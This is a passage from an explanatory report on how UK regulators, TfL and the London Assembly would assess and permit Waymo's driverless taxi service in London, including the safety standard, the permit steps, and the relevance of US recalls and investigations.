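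Whether Waymo meets the British standard depends on how much safer careful drivers are than average ones. Waymo's injury crash rate in the US is 18% of the human benchmark, so its cars do at least as well as careful drivers if those drivers' rate is at least 18% of the average. That seems likely, because other people crash into careful drivers too, and Waymo's figures count crashes regardless of fault. In the two illustrative London cases given earlier, where the human crash rate is lower, the threshold rises to 36% or 72%. If careful drivers crash half as often as average ones, Waymo would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

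The government can't do this calculation with real numbers because its 2025 call for evidence produced neither a clear definition of a careful and competent driver nor a crash rate for one.

### Why the government chose this standard

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When a previous government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

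Some respondents in 2025 still thought the standard too low for machines that don't get tired. The government kept it for three reasons: nobody had defined a higher standard that officials could measure, a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses the same one, and extra requirements would delay vehicles that could reduce deaths and injuries. The last reason assumes that the vehicles are already safer than the drivers they would replace, which nobody has measured in London.

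### A test of behaviour

The government proposes to judge vehicles mainly by how they behave, not by their crash rates. It grouped the behaviour of careful and competent drivers under five headings:

- vehicle control
- anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards
- obeying traffic rules
- interacting with other road users
- adapting to road conditions

It added two principles specific to automated vehicles. The vehicles must stay within the limits of their authorisation, and their makers must design them for the territory where they will operate.

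The British approval process resembles a driving test. The two agencies that will assess the pilot services have already adapted the framework used by British driving examiners into a set of competencies for automated vehicles.

Under this approach, the US investigations may be more useful to British officials than the US crash rate. In the Santa Monica case, NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's car anticipated a hazard near a school. In Austin, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke a traffic rule. Both cases concern behaviour on the government's list, and the crash rate does not include the Austin violations.

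In its consultation, the government also cites Waymo's peer-reviewed results over 56.7 million miles, including 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. It concludes that current services perform better on average than an "average human driver", but warns that the findings come from one operator and may not hold for future services in the UK.

The consultation also mentions an operator that compares its software with an "ideal human driver" who is never distracted or tired. It suggests that this model may resemble a careful and competent driver. The description fits NIEON, the model Waymo appears to have used for Santa Monica. But NIEON only partly resembles a careful and competent driver, because it does not test whether such a driver would have slowed down earlier. The government's discussion of Waymo's results does not mention the school bus recall,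 which was six months old by then.

### The APS permit, step by step

The government plans to bring the Act's full authorisation scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle under it until the safety principles take effect. The consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

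Until then, companies can apply to run a pilot under the Department for Transport's guidance, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), published on 31 March. An applicant's ADS must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", so pilots face much the same standard as the full scheme. A driverless taxi service in London needs four decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | What it covers |
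|---|---|---|
| Vehicle special order | Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), for the transport secretary | Exemptions from vehicle rules, such as the one against leaving a car unattended, with safety conditions |
| Listing as self-driving | Transport secretary | Whether the car can drive itself safely and lawfully |
| APS permit | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), for the transport secretary | The passenger service and the company providing it |
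| Local consent | TfL | Whether the service may run in London |

The part of the Act that creates the APS permit came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The process runs as follows:

1. The company discusses its plans with the VCA, the DVSA and the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. The department also urges it to approach TfL and the emergency services early.
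2. The VCA assesses the car. It audits the company's safety processes and examines its safety case, a documented argument that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. It also runs its own spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation.
3. The DVSA assesses the operator on paper and on site, and inspects the vehicles. It can do this while the VCA is working.
4. The DVSA consults any traffic authorities and emergency services that the service would substantially affect.
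5. The DVSA asks TfL for consent, and TfL has six weeks to reply.
6. If TfL consents, the DVSA decides whether to grant the permit and on what conditions.

To get a permit, a company must show that it is of good repute, has enough money, can run the service competently and can keep passengers and other road users safe. It also needs an incident plan that covers how emergency crews can get into a car, stop it from moving or move it out of the way.

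The department restricts remote assistance to advice. Operators must provide tested response plans, evidence that their communications are fast and reliable enough, and a fallback if the connection fails. These rules would let officials ask how Waymo prevents wrong answers like the one its agent gave in Austin on 12 January, but they do not require Waymo to state how often its agents are wrong.

Each permit specifies the area, the vehicles and the period it covers. Permits can legally last up to five years, but the first will last about 12 to 18 months, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). Siddartha Khastgir, head of safe autonomy research at the University of Warwick, welcomed this approach in *WMG professor comments on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services)* (2026) because regulators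 will periodically reassess operators instead of giving them an indefinite licence.

### What TfL's consent covers

TfL can only answer yes or no. If it wants changes to a service, it has to negotiate them before the DVSA makes its formal request. If TfL refuses, it must give written reasons, and the application ends. If it does not reply within six weeks, or refuses without giving reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

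The Act sets no criteria for the decision. The government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), suggests that TfL consider subjects including its own transport policies, pick-up points, the number of vehicles, hours of service, accessibility and what the cars do between passengers. It says TfL does not have to judge how safely or lawfully the car drives, because the national agencies do that.

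Under this division of work, the VCA and the DVSA are mainly responsible for examining Waymo's crash statistics and recalls, but the guidance doesn't forbid TfL to consider them and states that authorities have considerable discretion. TfL has a stronger reason to examine the San Francisco power cut, when stalled Waymo cars blocked junctions, because keeping traffic moving is part of its job.

If a permit holder later asks to add vehicles, the DVSA must seek TfL's consent again. Waymo has said it will start in London with a few cars, so TfL could use its experience with those cars to decide whether to allow more.

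### How the government can change or withdraw a permit

The procedure appears in the draft *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026*. After consulting on the draft, the Department for Transport said it would make only one change, to let officials share more information with emergency responders.

The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit without the holder's agreement on several grounds. Some of them closely match what Waymo's cars have done in the United States:

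- Several vehicles commit the same or similar traffic offences, as Waymo's cars did beside school buses in Austin.
- A vehicle causes serious or repeated disruption to traffic, as stalled cars did in San Francisco.
- A vehicle causes an unacceptable delay to an emergency worker responding to an emergency.
- The government reasonably believes that there are serious safety concerns about a vehicle.

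Other grounds include a breach of the permit's conditions and a material change in the circumstances that led to the permit.

The DVSA, acting for the transport secretary, must normally give notice and consider replies from the permit holder and TfL before suspending a permit. In urgent cases it can suspend the permit first and consider their replies afterwards. TfL can't veto the decision or suspend the permit itself. The permit holder has 28 days to request an internal review.

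The school district in Austin could only ask Waymo to stay off the road during school bus hours, but the DVSA could impose such a restriction in London by varying the permit.

It would have fewer options for smaller penalties, because the section of the Act that provides civil sanctions for breaking permit rules did not come into force with the rest of Part 5 in May. During the pilots, the police and local authorities will enforce traffic law in the usual way, for example by sending a penalty notice to the car's registered keeper.

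### Whether Waymo must disclose its US recalls and investigations

Nothing in Part 5 of the Act, the draft regulations or the government's guidance for applicants and local authorities requires a company to disclose foreign crash data, recalls or open investigations, or requires officials to consider them. The 12 application subjects listed in DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit* do not include a foreign safety record.

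The VCA's assessment also draws on the draft UN regulation, which covers how companies monitor and report on vehicles already in service. That regulation might lead to a duty to report faults found abroad, but the British guidance does not explicitly include one.

American evidence could still enter the process in several ways.

| Evidence from the US | Do the British texts mention it? | How it could enter the process |
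|---|---|---|
| Experience of running a taxi service | Yes, experience "in the UK or elsewhere" | The check on good repute |
| California's freeway restriction | Not by name, but officials may consider permits "modified, suspended or withdrawn" | The check on good repute |
| Crash statistics | No | Waymo's safety case |
| Recalls | No | The VCA's audit of Waymo's safety processes |
| Open NHTSA and NTSB investigations | No | Questions from the VCA or the DVSA |

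The check on good repute is the most explicit of these. California's November 2026 order barring Waymo from freeways looks like the kind of permit change the Department for Transport had in mind, although the guidance says only that officials "may" consider such things and does not say whether foreign permits count. A recall or an open investigation is not a change to a permit, so Waymo could argue that neither belongs under this heading.

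If Waymo uses its American crash record in its safety case, the VCA will have to judge whether that record supports the safety claim. It would have good reason to ask about the school bus recall, which the crash figures do not reflect. The VCA can ask for more information, and the DVSA can make any enquiries it thinks necessary.

The draft regulations also allow the government to withdraw a permit if the applicant made a false statement about an important fact, even unknowingly, or made an important prediction that did not come true. If Waymo told the DVSA that a software update had solved a problem and the problem returned, it could lose its permit. This rule applies to statements, so it gives officials less help if Waymo leaves something out. The Act contains an offence covering false or withheld safety information, but the government plans to bring that part of the Act into force in 2027.

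Once a London service is running, the operator must report safety defects "or allegations of" them within 24 hours of learning of them. The duty covers incidents involving vehicles under the British permit. If a fault appeared in Texas in software that the London cars also used, Waymo would arguably have to report it, but the guidance is unclear.

NHTSA publishes the documents that open its investigations, so British officials can learn about them without Waymo's help. The VCA could ask Waymo for what the public can't see before deciding, including its answers to NHTSA's questions, the video from Santa Monica and the number of times its cars have met a stopped school bus.

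### The London Assembly's inquiry

The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, spent several months investigating driverless taxis in 2026. For its June session on safety, it summarised the dispute in *How safe are robocabs*. Supporters argued that automated cars are less likely to crash, while sceptics argued that comparisons with human drivers are misleading and that the cars have not yet driven enough miles.

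The London Assembly Transport Committee published the inquiry's findings on 12 October in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee heard from Jeff Tumlin, San Francisco's director of transportation when driverless taxis arrived there, and reported that he questioned the operators' "bold safety claims".

Tumlin's evidence is valuable because he ran the transport agency of a city that had to deal with driverless cars. His doubts do not refute the finding that Waymo greatly reduced injury crashes there, but that finding does not count problems such as blocked junctions and delayed fire engines.

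The committee noted that the operators' claims rest on studies of US cities and said it remained "unconvinced that this will necessarily translate onto London's complex road network". Its doubt is reasonable because none of Waymo's crash comparisons covers British roads. The committee did not say that the cars would be unsafe in London, and its doubt is not evidence that they would be.

The committee also had concerns that better crash statistics would not resolve. Witnesses described cars that hesitated or manoeuvred unexpectedly, and poor coordination with the emergency services. The committee heard no convincing plan to protect passengers during an assault or a medical emergency. The cars on trial could not take wheelchairs, and private hire drivers feared for their livelihoods.

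The committee made recommendations to both TfL and the government:

- TfL's guidance on consent should require clear plans for sharing data, accessibility, passenger safety and working with the emergency services.
- TfL should seek a fair transition, with funding, for private hire drivers.
- The government should give TfL the power to license and regulate the new services.

The third would include powers to issue and withdraw APS permits and to limit vehicle numbers once the full rules take effect in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, was also seeking more powers. Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, found the committee's case persuasive.

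If TfL issued the permits, it would presumably also judge whether a company was of good repute, and so decide how much Waymo's record in California mattered. The VCA could still test the cars, so each city would not need its own team of engineers. A limit on fleet size would help reduce congestion and the harm from a fault that affected every car at once, but it would also slow the collection of evidence about safety in London.

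### What the government and the industry want

The government wants to keep the permits national. In the Department for Transport's consultation response, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme government response* (2026), the roads minister, Simon Lightwood, wrote that safety was the highest priority and that the public could be confident it would be "independently assessed, upheld, and enforced". The government also wants the industry to grow, and the response, published in April, said the scheme would attract investment and create skilled jobs. Safety and growth can conflict, because a slow and careful approval process makes Britain less attractive to the companies the government wants to bring in.

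The industry wants approval soon. In July, the trade body techUK (2026) told the Assembly that driverless services would be "a reality in London this year", provided TfL approved the pilot applications under consideration. Operators also opposed a standard above careful and competent driving, arguing that it would be unrealistic and impossible to measure. But companies in the sector generally supported short permits for the first pilots.

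TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide whether to consent, but when the committee reported in October, TfL had still not said when it would publish the guidance. It had, however, approved a supervised service.

### Why Uber and Wayve opened with drivers aboard

In August, TfL granted private hire licences to cars running Wayve's software on the Uber app (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). Caroline Russell, chair of the London Assembly's Transport Committee, said the approval covered up to 15 vehicles for a year (London Assembly, 2026, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*). The service opened on 3 September with 12 cars.

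The companies used TfL's ordinary private hire system instead of applying for an APS permit. Popa explained that under that system, the licensed driver in the seat must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the car, even when the software is driving. No company had completed even the first stage of the APS process in London by then.

Popa called the reason for the drivers "legal rather than technical". That explains why the cars needed drivers once Uber and Wayve had chosen private hire licences, but not why the companies chose those licences. They may have wanted to avoid waiting for an APS permit, or Wayve's software may not have been ready to run without a driver. The launch therefore doesn't show that the law was the only reason the cars had drivers.

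### The competing explanations for the delay

The government had pledged that driverless taxis would reach London by spring 2026, according to Kersley. The Financial Times' sources blamed the delay on TfL's lack of guidelines. Kersley also cited infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and City Hall politics.

The committee's report supports part of the Financial Times' account by confirming that TfL had not published its guidance. But TfL does not legally need guidance to give or refuse consent. It also cannot block an application by doing nothing, because six weeks of silence after a formal request counts as consent.

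Missing guidance could still cause a delay before that point. A refusal ends an application, so a company that doesn't know what TfL wants has good reason to keep talking instead of pressing for a decision. TfL can't approve an application conditionally, so it also has a reason to settle everything first. Popa reported that no company had finished the first stage by September, which is consistent with such a delay but equally consistent with unfinished technical assessments.

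TechUK said in July that applications were awaiting TfL's approval, which seems to suggest that they had got further. If the DVSA had made formal requests for consent by then, TfL's six weeks would have run out by early September. TechUK may have meant informal discussions, or the private hire licences that TfL granted less than two weeks later.

The DVSA stopped accepting new accounts on its permit application site "for now", according to its undated notice *Create an account*. This probably did not delay Waymo, which had applied by late August.

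Kersley, Popa and the Financial Times' sources did not name any US investigation as a cause. City AM suggested in January that the US investigations might matter to British regulators, but there is no public evidence that they have delayed Waymo's application.
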